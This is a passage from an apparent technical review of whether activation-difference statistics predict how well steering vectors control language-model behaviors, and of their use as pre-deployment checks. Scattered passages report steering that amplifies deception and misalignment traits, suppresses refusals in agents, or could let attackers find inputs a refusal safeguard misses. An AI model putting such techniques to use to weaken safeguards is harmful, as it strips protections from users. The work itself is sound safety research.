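A high d' did not lead to high coefficients. For myopic reward, d' reached 29.3 on activations from the end of the prompt, but the coefficients were 0.12, 0.47 and 0.00 in the three models. Those activations separate well partly because the two system prompts always differ in the same way. The test activations came from the end of the response, where the model may represent the behavior differently.

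Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. In their geometric model, part of the steering vector points sideways from the ideal direction for a given input. Activation differences reveal the size of this sideways part, but not whether it will help or hinder the behavior.

### From layers to behaviors

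Choosing a layer assumes that the behavior can be steered and determines only where to steer it. The recovered share measures each behavior against its own best result, so even a behavior that barely responds to steering can score 100 percent. In the multiple-choice test, d' identified the best layer for sycophancy in Qwen, but steering there raised accuracy only from 0.62 to 0.74.

Hundia and colleagues' results also allow a small comparison between behaviors. The next table gives the range of the highest d' across the three models and the average improvement at the best layer. The free-text columns use activations from the last token of the prompt.

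| Behavior | d', multiple choice | Gain, multiple choice | d', free text | Gain, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | 7.6–10.0 | 0.55 | 13.6–29.3 | 0.64 |
| Hallucination | 5.0–6.0 | 0.49 | 14.3–16.7 | 0.73 |
| Corrigibility | 5.0–6.0 | 0.40 | 8.5–9.7 | 0.35 |
| Sycophancy | 2.0–2.5 | 0.13 | 14.3–20.8 | 0.50 |
| Survival instinct | 1.7–1.9 | 0.27 | 5.2–9.4 | 0.76 |

In multiple choice, the three behaviors with the highest d' also gained the most. In free text, however, survival instinct had the lowest d' and the largest gain. Five behaviors are too few for a firm conclusion, and corrigibility had less room to improve because it started from a high score. Still, d' can rank behaviors badly even when it finds good layers.

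### Fifty behaviors in one model

Bas and Novak (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. (*What Can We Actually Steer?* is another version of the same paper.) They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviors, and GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers expressed each one. The correlation between this trait score and what they call vector separation was −0.045 (p = 0.76). With 50 behaviors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which makes a strong positive relationship unlikely.

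However, the paper describes separation in one place as the difference in activations between positive and negative examples, and in another as the difference in their trait scores. The difference in trait scores measures how well the prompts brought out the behavior in the training text, which is not a geometric property.

The regression results offer a clue. In a simple regression,

slope = correlation × (spread of the outcome / spread of the predictor)

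Bas and Novak report a slope of −0.055, so the trait scores varied only about 1.2 times as much as the separation values. Similar spreads would be natural if both were on the same 100-point scale, which suggests that separation was the difference in trait scores. But activation differences could also have a similar spread by coincidence.

Neither version is the same as directional agreement, since even the activation version depends on the lengths of the individual differences. Gao and colleagues cite the study as evidence that separability doesn't reliably predict steering, but the study didn't measure d' either.

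Bas and Novak's outcome measure is also a problem because it is the final trait score, not the increase over the unsteered model. A chat model probably scores high on agreeableness before any steering, so a high final score doesn't show that the vector had much effect.

Their results by type of behavior are more informative. They compared steering with simply telling the same model to adopt the behavior:

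| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment traits, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. They are alarmed by how easily steering amplifies misalignment traits, since anyone with access to a model's activations could do this without retraining the model.

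The misalignment scores should be interpreted with some caution because steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Bas and Novak do not describe filtering answers for fluency. Some hallucination scores were more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, and garbled text may account for part of that difference.

Fan and colleagues also found that steering success depended on the type of behavior. With mean-difference vectors, success rates were 9 to 12 percent for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, and 20 to 30 percent for styles, personas and topics. Behaviors that can be described precisely, such as writing in capitals, are evidently no easier to steer than vaguer ones, such as being extraverted.

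### Steering summaries

Summarization is a more practical test because the model must stay faithful to a source text while being steered. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters to summarize chats, news articles and scientific papers. They built each steering vector from 100 pairs of texts and measured most of the effects with automatic classifiers instead of a judge.

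Steering controlled the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average sentiment of news summaries, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from −0.08 to 0.20 with a multiplier of 1 and to 0.79 with a multiplier of 2. Asking for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27.

Toxicity hardly changed until the multiplier exceeded about 2, and by then the text was becoming incoherent. The researchers think safety training is the reason. If so, a vector can represent a behavior accurately and still fail to produce coherent examples of it, because later layers counteract it. Activation differences at the steered layer may not show this.

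The summaries worsened in two stages as the multiplier increased. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that weren't in the source. At higher multipliers, they repeated words associated with the vector. A fluency filter would catch the repetition but could easily miss the invented facts.

Combining steering with a matching instruction gave the best balance between effect and damage. In Gemma 3 12B, multipliers of ±0.5 with an instruction changed sentiment about as much as ±1.5 without one. Skipping steering at tokens where the activation already lay beyond the positive mean (t > 1) reduced the damage but also weakened the effect.

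### Multiple-choice vectors on written answers

The vectors for summaries came from complete texts. *How Far Can You Steer?* instead steers written answers with vectors and settings chosen on multiple-choice questions. For each of three behaviors, four models answered 24 prompts, and a judge that wasn't told which answers were steered rated them from 0 to 4.

| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
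|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behavior that increased when steered up and decreased when steered down. Hallucination increased slightly whether steering was meant to raise or lower it, although the settings had been chosen because they worked on multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1, some steered answers were still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit.

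Hundia and colleagues had far more success with hallucination, using vectors averaged over written responses. At the best layers, the score rose from no more than 0.28 to between 0.86 and 1.00 in all three models. Either the training data or the steering strength may explain the difference, because *How Far Can You Steer?* allows only multipliers that lower scores on knowledge and reasoning tests by at most about three percentage points. Whatever the cause, good results with a multiple-choice vector don't guarantee control over written answers.

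### Directional agreement in free text

Robertson and colleagues come closest to testing directional agreement itself. They studied 20 concepts, including sycophancy, hedging and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept, they combined five pairs of opposite instructions with 100 questions to get 500 activation differences. They measured agreement as the mean pairwise cosine similarity between these differences at the last prompt token, but built the steering vectors from activations averaged over the response.

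Layers with high agreement were more likely to give strong steering. Robertson and colleagues then let a search algorithm choose multipliers and layers, with either all layers available or only the 15 with the highest agreement. When limited to those 15, the algorithm needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to reach 95 percent of the best score it found, and the best score hardly changed. The limit noticeably lowered scores for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

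Agreement computed from the averaged responses did not predict the best layers well. Hundia and colleagues, by contrast, found that d' worked best on averaged responses. The studies used different behaviors and models, and neither calculated the other's statistic, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

The evidence is thinner for comparisons between concepts. Robertson and colleagues note that concepts with similarly strong agreement could differ widely in their best scores, but they don't report how agreement correlates with the best score across the 20 concepts. That correlation would be the free-text counterpart of Braun's multiple-choice result.

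To explain those differences, they propose a ratio called granularity:

granularity = mean cosine between differences from the same question / mean cosine between all differences

A high value means that different instructions give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from question to question. Humor might work this way if the model represents a joke about taxes differently from one about dating. A single vector can then only approximate the direction for each question. The value can also fall below 1, because a fifth of the pairs from different questions share the same instructions, which makes their directions more alike.

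Across all 60 combinations, granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best steering score. Pooling the models could distort this result because they differ in both quantities, but the published scores for each concept also give negative rank correlations within each model, of about −0.38 for Gemma 3 27B, −0.45 for Llama and −0.51 for Gemma 2 2B. This moderate but consistent relationship suggests that the way the differences disagree matters, as well as how much they disagree.

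The steering score averages a rating for the concept with a rating for coherence, so a perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the concept still gets 50 out of 100. The best score for "evil" in Gemma 2 2B was 55.3, which may be little better than no steering.

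## Why agreement should give control, and where the argument can fail

In multiple-choice tests, behaviors with high directional agreement are usually easier to steer, but a correlation doesn't explain why. The usual explanation is that consistent activation differences reveal a direction the model uses for the behavior, so a push along that direction changes the behavior. This argument needs five premises:

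1. Activation differences that agree reveal one shared direction.
2. That direction stands for the behavior, and not for something else the pairs have in common.
3. The later layers act on it.
4. The effect stays roughly proportional to the strength of the push.
5. New inputs resemble those in the pairs.

Directional agreement measures only whether the differences share a direction. The other premises depend on how the experimenter wrote the pairs, how the later layers work, and where the vector will be used.

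### One shared direction

With 250 pairs, an agreement of 0.19 is far above chance, so even the least steerable datasets in Braun's experiments typically have a shared direction. But this direction can be a small part of each difference. The average squared cosine is at least the square of the average cosine, so an agreement of 0.48 guarantees only that the shared direction accounts for at least 23 percent of a difference's squared length on average. At 0.19, the guaranteed share is about 4 percent.

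Subtracting the steering vector from every difference leaves remainders that may have a structure of their own. They average zero, so any consistent pattern in them must cancel out across the pairs. An experimenter can look for such a pattern by finding the direction in which the remainders vary most. If that direction accounts for much of their variance, the pairs may fall into groups, as they do with balanced answer letters. If no direction stands out, "one shared direction plus scatter" is a fair description of the data.

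### The behavior or something else the pairs share

The artificial activations in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* make it possible to check this premise, because their true direction v₀ is known:

x = αv₀ + Σ βᵢvᵢ

The vectors vᵢ represent other features, such as topic or tone. There were up to 100 times as many features as coordinates, so the features had to overlap, as many researchers believe they do in real models. This is called superposition. Only 20 to 120 of the other features were active in any one activation. The coefficient α averaged 0.2 to 1.8 higher in positive activations than in negative ones. The coefficients βᵢ came from the same distribution in both classes.

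Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether the separation statistics vary with how accurately the steering vector recovers the true direction, how many features are active, or how much the features overlap. They used 400 pairs per setting, and the table gives rank correlations over 6,000 runs.

| Statistic | Accuracy of the recovered direction | Number of active features | Overlap between features |
|---|---|---|---|
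| Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) | 0.91 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Directional agreement | 0.90 | −0.33 | −0.01 |

Both statistics mainly track how well the steering vector recovers the true direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that this is why the statistics predict steerability in real models, since steering works to the extent that the vector approximates that direction.

However, the simulation has no shared confound. The other features have the same distribution in both classes, so they average out and only v₀ differs systematically between positive and negative activations. Premise 2 is therefore true by construction.

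The argument would fail if the same large vector, at right angles to v₀, were added to every positive activation. As with the instructions in Braun's prompts, this would raise agreement while turning the steering vector away from the behavior. It would also raise SNR, because it would lengthen the steering vector without changing the variance. Neither statistic can therefore be used to distinguish a behavior from a confound.

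The simulation also covers lower agreements than the real data. Its parameters imply agreements of at most about 0.1, where the number of pairs limits how well the vector recovers v₀. The average agreement in Braun's groups of datasets ran from 0.19 to 0.48. With 250 pairs, the averaging formula gives a cosine between the steering vector and the true average difference of about 0.94 at the bottom of that range and 0.99 at the top. That gain is too small to explain a mean steering effect more than nine times as large. In real data, high agreement must go along with something else that helps steering, such as a longer vector or a direction that the later layers use more.

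A label can also be wrong about what a direction represents. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a direction for "unknown" from trivia questions. They gave each of three models six attempts per question and labeled a question "unknown" if no attempt was correct. The models could reply that they didn't know, and they had declined to answer 68 to 92 percent of the "unknown" questions. The mean difference therefore mainly separated questions the models would decline from questions they would answer correctly. Steering along it did make the models decline more often, so an experimenter who wanted to control what the models know would have had a vector that worked, but for a different behavior.

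### Reading a behavior and producing it

The best direction for detecting a behavior can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose a model stores a behavior s in one coordinate, mixed with interference n, while a second coordinate contains only the interference:

activation = (s + n, n)

Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives s exactly, so the best direction for reading s is (1, −1). The second coordinate is unrelated to the behavior and helps only by cancelling the interference. The behavior changes the activation along (1, 0), which is also the direction of the mean difference. If we steered along (1, −1), half of the steering vector's squared length would go toward changing the interference.

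Sadeghi and Becker tested this on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They constructed a series of directions

w ∝ (Σ + cI)⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix and v is the mean difference. A small c gives a direction adjusted for unrelated variation, much like linear discriminant analysis, and a very large c gives the mean difference itself. They compared steering effects at a fixed side effect, measured by how much the model's predictions changed on neutral sentences.

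Reading worked best when c was about equal to the average variance per coordinate. A random positive example then scored higher than a random negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent along the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with c between 10 and 316 times that variance. For truthfulness, the best direction for reading had 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's steering effect. The best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

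*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar gap when steering a Llama model between two conflicting instructions, such as one to write JSON and one to write plain text. A direction that separated the cases well scored only 0.156 for steering and caused refusals and repetition, while an averaged direction scored 0.530.

These results support using mean differences rather than trained classifiers. Steering can also work when the classes overlap, since they overlapped considerably along the directions that steered best.

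But a mean difference can reflect behavior that has already happened. In Contrastive Activation Addition, the experimenter writes the answer letter and then reads the activation, so the difference may represent that the text contains a myopic answer, not that the model is about to give one. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) call the first kind a detection feature and the second a prediction feature.

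The study covered six behaviors, including myopic reward and sycophancy, in four models that reason in writing before they answer. The researchers cut each response after every sentence, had the model complete it ten times from each cut, and recorded how often the behavior appeared. Depending on the model and dataset, between 23 and 88 percent of prompts could lead to responses either with or without the behavior, so the model often settled on one only while reasoning.

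A linear classifier trained on activations from all stages of the response predicted the more likely outcome with 64 to 91 percent accuracy. The same kind of classifier trained only on the final answers was much less accurate during the reasoning. The gap narrowed toward the end and disappeared in the final answer, where the behavior was already in the text. A direction that detects a behavior already in the text is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will produce it.

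Kortukov and colleagues then controlled the models without adding any vector, by sampling several candidates for each next sentence and keeping the one that a prediction classifier rated highest or lowest. In gpt-oss-20b, this lowered the share of answers that obeyed an instruction hidden in the input data from 85 to 58 percent. Mean-difference steering had broken almost all outputs on the same test. Prediction features are therefore useful for choosing between sentences, but this experiment didn't test whether they would steer better as vectors added to the activations.

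### How later layers use a direction

*Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a model's activations can contain readable information that has no causal connection to its output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a formula for how strong the connection is. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. For a small push along v, the change in that probability is approximately the product of three factors:

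- **Capacity** is how much the push changes the output logits at all, as a standard deviation across tokens weighted by their probabilities.
- **Responsiveness** is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. If the concept's tokens have a total probability q, it equals √(q(1 − q)).
- **Alignment** is the correlation between the changes in the logits and membership in the concept, so it is positive if the push favors the concept's tokens.

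Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models. Their main test used 16,000 text excerpts and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. When only capacity was low, steering with the mean difference had 84 percent less effect than when all three factors were high. Low responsiveness alone reduced the effect by 95 percent. With low alignment, the mean-difference vector could suppress its own concept.

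Only a small part of the activation space has much capacity. In each of the four models, the median effective number of directions to which the output was sensitive was between 23 and 47, around 1 percent of the number of coordinates. Mean differences had 90 percent more capacity than random directions and 26 percent more than trained classifiers. So the mean difference tends to be a useful direction, but its construction doesn't guarantee this.

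Alignment is a harder problem for any fixed vector. Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would best promote a concept in each context and compared these directions across contexts. In early layers, the directions were nearly at right angles to each other. Their cosine similarity rose in later layers but stayed below 0.2 in most models.

A fixed vector can still be useful. The identity that links pairwise cosines to R also applies to the locally best directions. If their mean pairwise cosine is 0.2, their average direction has a mean cosine of about √0.2, or 0.45, with each of them. If it is 0.04, that figure falls to 0.2, and the best directions for many contexts could have negative cosines with the average. Consistency among the locally best directions is closer to what steering requires than consistency among activation differences, but measuring it takes derivatives of the model's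 output.

Whether steering works also depends on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that steering failed at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, even though a small trained network could recover the correct next word from that layer more than 70 percent of the time on tasks such as arithmetic and naming capitals.

### Strong pushes

Steerability is a slope, so it describes pushes in the range where the effect is still roughly proportional. One reason proportionality breaks down is that each later layer rescales its input to a standard length, a step called normalization. Suppose that the activation h is at right angles to the steering vector, and let x be the length of the push relative to the activation:

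x = λ|v| / |h|

After the steered activation is rescaled to length one, its component along the steering vector is x / √(1 + x²), and its component along the original activation shrinks to 1 / √(1 + x²).

| Relative push x | Component along the steering vector | What remains of the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
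| 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Up to a push of about 0.5, the component along the vector grows almost in proportion to the push. Doubling the push from 1 to 2 increases that component by only a quarter and removes more than a third of what remained of the original activation. Stronger pushes mostly erase the prompt's contribution to the activation.

Suppose the propensity rises in proportion to this component, by at most 3. If a behavior has an unsteered propensity of −4, steering can raise it only to −1, where the matching answer has a probability of 27 percent. Steering would fail for this behavior even if all its activation differences agreed perfectly. The maximum increase depends on the vector's direction, not its length, so a larger multiplier can make up for a short vector but can't raise the maximum.

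*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives a similar curve for a simplified language model. As steering strength increases, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve based on the tanh function. The probabilities of most individual words instead rise to a peak and then fall, and words outside the concept peak earlier than words within it. Over some range of strengths, the concept is therefore already likely but the model still has many words to choose from. For real transformers, the paper proves that the output stops depending on the prompt as steering strength grows without limit. In experiments on eleven models, the concept's probability mostly followed the predicted S-shape. Exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely next token.

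Steering strengths differ enough between published comparisons for this to matter. For two of their three models, Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at roughly x = 0.1. Kortukov and colleagues scaled their vectors to the length of the mean activation and tried multipliers in steps of 0.5, so the weakest steering they tried was at about x = 0.5. Some of the cases where steering broke the output might have worked at a lower strength.

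A second kind of saturation comes from the softmax. Responsiveness is 0.5 when a concept's tokens have a total probability of one half, but only 0.03 when they have a probability of 0.001. With the other two factors fixed, the same push would change the probability one-sixteenth as much in the second case. Shafran and Geva found that, as long as the text stayed fairly fluent, about 94.5 percent of the probability gained through steering went to tokens already among the top 2.5 percent. Random directions showed the same pattern, so the limit comes mainly from the context.

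This may help explain why the geometric measures work better in multiple-choice tests than in free text. A multiple-choice question makes both answer letters likely, and the logit difference is taken before the softmax, so responsiveness hardly matters. In free text, the words that would express a behavior may be so unlikely that even a vector with the right direction has little effect.

### New inputs

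Agreement is measured on the pairs used to build the vector, so a narrow set of pairs can make it misleadingly high. If every question about myopic reward involves money, the differences may agree because the questions share a topic. Testing on randomly held-out questions from the same dataset wouldn't reveal this. A better check is to leave out a whole topic, build the vector from the rest, and measure its cosine with the differences from the omitted topic.

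The choice of text can change which direction steers best. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found a direction between the best reader and the mean difference that steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the mean difference. They built these directions from complete reviews but steered the models on other prompts. When the texts matched, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

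Inputs can also differ in how settled the model's answer is. Sadeghi and Becker steered all their trivia questions along the "unknown" direction and compared two kinds of wrong answer. For wrong answers that the model rarely repeated, steering raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points. For those it repeated at least four times out of five, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. The vector was equally strong in both groups, so the weaker effect must come from the inputs. If a developer builds pairs from questions that the model answers inconsistently, the results may look much better than they will on questions that it answers consistently.

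### When agreement is low

Low agreement might rule out steering, at least with one fixed vector, even if high agreement doesn't guarantee control. Braun interprets low agreement as a sign that no single direction represents the behavior well, but differences can also disagree for other reasons.

With few pairs, sampling noise makes the average difference inaccurate. If this is why steering fails, steering should improve as the experimenter adds pairs, and vectors from two separate halves of the data should differ. Noise can't explain most of Braun's results, because averaging 250 pairs removes most of it even at an agreement of 0.19. A few datasets whose vectors converge slowly, such as average utilitarianism, may be exceptions.

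A dataset may combine several sub-behaviors that the model represents separately. If K sub-behaviors are equally common, and their directions have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the mean difference has a cosine of 1/√K with each direction. Agreement is then 0.71 for two sub-behaviors and 0.5 for four. Without any other variation, agreement would fall to 0.19 only with about 28 sub-behaviors, so they are unlikely to fully explain the lowest values.

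If a behavior consists of K sub-behaviors with different directions, the effect of steering with the mean difference depends on the angles between those directions. Suppose that on each input, the later layers respond to the direction of that input's sub-behavior. If the directions are at right angles, the mean difference still pushes every input the right way, but less efficiently. A sub-behavior's own vector, at the same length, would have √K times the effect on its inputs.

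Sub-behaviors that partly oppose each other are worse. If 80 percent of the pairs follow one direction, 20 percent follow another, and the cosine between the two is −0.5, the mean difference has a negative dot product with the smaller group's direction. A fifth of the inputs would be anti-steerable, but agreement would still look good at 0.72 because it is an average and the majority dominates it.

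In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as multi-dimensional cones, whereas earlier work had suggested a single direction. A behavior that spans several dimensions can still respond to one vector. If every direction within a cone promotes a behavior, so does any weighted average of those directions, because the average also lies within the cone. Differences scattered across such a cone would lower agreement without preventing control. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that intervening on one direction can affect another at a right angle to it, so geometry alone can't show whether two sub-behaviors are separate.

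Agreement may be low even when the model has a single direction for the behavior, because the two members of a pair differ less along that direction than they do in unrelated ways. Averaging over pairs recovers the direction, and steering works once the multiplier is large enough. If this explanation is right, the anti-steerable share should be low despite the low agreement, and agreement should rise when the experimenter gives less weight to the coordinates that vary most.

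Sadeghi and Becker's results show that something like this can happen. In some cases, a positive example scored higher than a negative one along the mean difference only 60 percent of the time, or a d' of about 0.36. Yet directions adjusted for unrelated variation separated the same classes almost perfectly on new examples, so the concept was clearly present. Steering still worked best near the mean difference. Because they measured separation between classes, not agreement within pairs, their results show only that unrelated variation can hide a usable direction.

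This explanation doesn't fit Braun's least steerable datasets, however, because about half of their test inputs moved the wrong way. If the vector accurately estimated a direction that the later layers use consistently, most inputs would move the right way, even with a short vector. Either these datasets contain conflicting sub-behaviors, or the later layers don't use the average direction consistently.

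### Telling the explanations apart

Clustering would help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter first removes the component due to the answer letters, because otherwise the clusters would probably just separate A from B. The experimenter then clusters half of the pairs, uses each cluster's average as a steering vector, and assigns each question in the other half to the cluster whose vector is closest to its activation difference. Finally, the experimenter scales the vectors to the same length and steers every group of questions with each one.

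| Cause of the low agreement | Effect of adding pairs | Effect of using one vector per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Steering improves | Worse than the overall mean, because each vector comes from fewer pairs |
| Several sub-behaviors | Little change | Each vector works best on its own group |
| Small direction, large unrelated variation | Little change once the vector is stable | All vectors have similar effects on all groups |

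Clustering algorithms find groups even in random scatter, so the experiment needs vectors from random groups of the same sizes as a control. If the cluster vectors do no better than these on questions from their own clusters, the clusters don't matter for steering. Repeating the procedure with different halves would show whether the same groups reappear.

Myopic reward would be a good first dataset because its steering slopes form two clusters and its vector converges too quickly for sampling noise to be the problem. If the activation differences fall into the same two groups, a separate vector for each group might steer both well. If they don't, the inputs probably differ in how the later layers respond, which no grouping of the activation differences would reveal.

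Braun did not steer with separate cluster vectors, and neither did Bhattarai and Alhanai. The closest evidence is Robertson and colleagues' granularity result, which fits the sub-behavior explanation.

Even if steering with several vectors worked, that would not make the behavior linearly controllable. The remaining test is to optimize a single vector directly for the behavior, limit its length, and try it on new inputs. If that vector works, low agreement was misleading because it relied on the mean difference. If it also fails, that is a much stronger reason to give up on a fixed vector than low agreement alone.

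## Using directional agreement as a check before deployment

Suppose a developer wants to use a steering vector to make a chat model less sycophantic, and has measured how closely the activation differences from 250 contrastive pairs agree in direction. The developer can use the vector, write better pairs, or choose another method, such as an optimized vector, a system prompt or further training. Directional agreement is worth measuring if it improves that choice.

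Directional agreement can mislead developers in two ways. If agreement is high but the steering vector fails, a developer may deploy the model with a safeguard that does little or has the opposite of its intended effect. This is usually the more serious mistake. If agreement is low, the developer may give up on a behavior that steering would have controlled.

### From a correlation to error rates

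In multiple-choice tests, agreement and steerability correlated at about 0.7 across behaviors. Let x be a behavior's agreement and y its steerability, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

y = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) z

where z is an independent standard normal variable. On a plot of z against x, behaviors scatter equally in all directions around the origin. Those with above-average agreement fill a half-plane. Those with above-average steerability fill another half-plane, turned by an angle of arccos(ρ). The two overlap in a wedge of 90 degrees plus arcsin(ρ). Dividing the wedge by 180 degrees gives the share of high-agreement behaviors that also have above-average steerability:

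1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

If the correlation between directional agreement and steerability is 0.7, one in four behaviors in the upper half by agreement falls in the lower half by steerability, compared with one in two by chance. The confidence interval for the correlation across Braun's 36 datasets is 0.57 to 0.87, which corresponds to error rates from 31 percent down to 16 percent.

A stricter cutoff lets through fewer bad behaviors but rejects many good ones:

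| Behaviors accepted | Share of them in the less steerable half | Share of the more steerable half rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Top half by agreement | 25% | 25% |
| Top quarter | 13% | 56% |
| Top tenth | 5% | 81% |

Being in the more steerable half is also a lenient standard, because steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way in Braun and colleagues' tests. If only one behavior in ten is reliable enough for a safety use, then with the same correlation, only about 47 percent of the top tenth by agreement would meet that standard, and the rest would be false passes.

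### Bounding the inputs that move the wrong way

A developer who uses a steering vector as a safeguard needs an upper bound on the anti-steerable share, meaning the share of inputs that move the wrong way, or on the share that move the wrong way by more than some harmless amount. A good average effect is not enough, because if a vector meant to strengthen refusals weakens them for 10 percent of dangerous requests, an attacker can search for those requests and use only them.

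Directional agreement is too imprecise to supply this bound. Its rank correlation with the anti-steerable share was −0.78. The shares ranged from 3 to 50 percent, so their standard deviation would be about 14 percentage points if they were spread evenly. Predictions based on a correlation of −0.78 would then have errors with a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. To be 95 percent sure that the true share is below 10 percent, the developer would need a predicted share below −4 percent, which is impossible. The errors are probably smaller for the most steerable behaviors, since a share can't fall below zero, but 36 datasets are too few to measure this well.

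Direct testing puts an upper limit on the anti-steerable share, the fraction of inputs that steering moves the wrong way. If none of n independent test inputs moves the wrong way, the 95 percent upper limit is about 3/n, so a limit of 1 percent requires about 300 inputs with no reversals. For the best of Braun and colleagues' datasets, a share of 3 percent among 500 inputs gives an upper limit of about 4.6 percent.

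The bound also has to hold for the prompts the model will receive in deployment. Tan and colleagues found that changing the prompt mostly preserved the ranking of behaviors but reduced the average effect. Pinto (2026) tested a larger change in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* by steering the same models in ordinary chat and as agents that work on tasks with tools. Pinto varied the steering strength in both settings and estimated the strength at which the vector reached half of its full effect.

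For a vector that suppressed refusals in Qwen2.5 7B, this strength fell from 17.0 in chat to 6.2 in the agent setting, so a developer who kept the chat setting would have steered the agent almost three times as hard as necessary. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 4.8 to 5.9. Testing at a single strength wouldn't have revealed these patterns. In the Llama model, the effect in the agent setting was 7 percent of the chat effect at one strength and 111 percent at another. Pinto also registered a method for forecasting the shifts, but it failed on new data.

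### A small steering trial as the main rival

For multiple-choice questions, trying the vector takes less compute than measuring agreement from scratch. Collecting activations from 250 pairs takes 500 runs of the model. Testing 100 questions without steering and with multipliers of −1 and 1 takes 300 runs, each generating a single token.

With enough questions, the trial is also more accurate than directional agreement. Suppose anti-steerable shares vary between behaviors as above and average one third. The share measured on 20 random questions would then correlate with the true share at about 0.80, roughly as well as agreement does. With 100 questions, the correlation would be about 0.95. These figures assume that the test questions resemble those the model will get in use, and predictions based on agreement depend on the same assumption.

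The developer needs the activations anyway to build the vector, so measuring agreement takes almost no extra computation. It saves the most work when there are many layers or candidate behaviors to compare, or when the behavior appears only in free text. A free-text trial requires long responses, several steering strengths and a judge. However, the evidence that agreement ranks behaviors correctly is also weakest for free-text behaviors.

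### Predicting success from the first tokens

Fan and colleagues used their 1.4 million steered answers to train a predictor that needs only the start of a response. The steered model writes up to six tokens. The method then runs the same text through the model without steering and measures, at several layers and tokens, how far steering moved each activation and how closely the movement follows the steering vector. A set of decision trees uses these measurements to predict whether the full answer will lack the concept, succeed or become incoherent.

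They scored the predictor with macro-F1. F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases found, and macro-F1 is its average over the three outcomes. With mean-difference vectors, the score was about 0.8 for new prompts and about 0.7 for the 30 concepts left out of training. The predictor correctly identified 87 to 93 percent of incoherent answers, but misclassified 20 to 37 percent of the successes as lacking the concept.

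These predictions are accurate enough to help choose a steering strength. Trying up to 20 strengths in order of predicted success achieved about 98 percent of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11 percent as many tokens. But producing the training data took about a day and a half on 15 GPUs for each combination of model and steering method. The 150 concepts are mostly formats, styles, personas and topics, so the score of 0.7 may not carry over to sycophancy or deception.

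Unlike directional agreement, the predictor applies to a single prompt at a single steering strength and works only once steering has begun, so it could be used after a check of agreement. Predictions based on the vector alone transferred poorly to new concepts. In Qwen3 1.7B, a version of the predictor that used only the vector's length and the multiplier scored 0.70 on familiar concepts and 0.56 on new ones.

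### Scores from the output step and from sparse autoencoders

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activation at an earlier layer. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next token first. Scoring every layer takes about 10 percent more compute than running the prompts alone.

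According to the paper, steering with the mean difference should have a negligible effect if the score stays below 0.05 at every layer, and is probably viable if the score exceeds 0.1 in at least one layer. The cutoffs come from three models and were checked on two others.

The rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between the score and the largest steering effect partly reflect concepts for which both were near zero. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it was 0.84 or higher in three others. The correlation was 0.18 when the comparison did not control for prompt format and number of possible answers. A high score can also accompany a weak effect. For gender, the score was 0.50, but the target word "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, and steering raised it by only 0.012. For safety work, the most serious limit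 is that the check requires a known target token.

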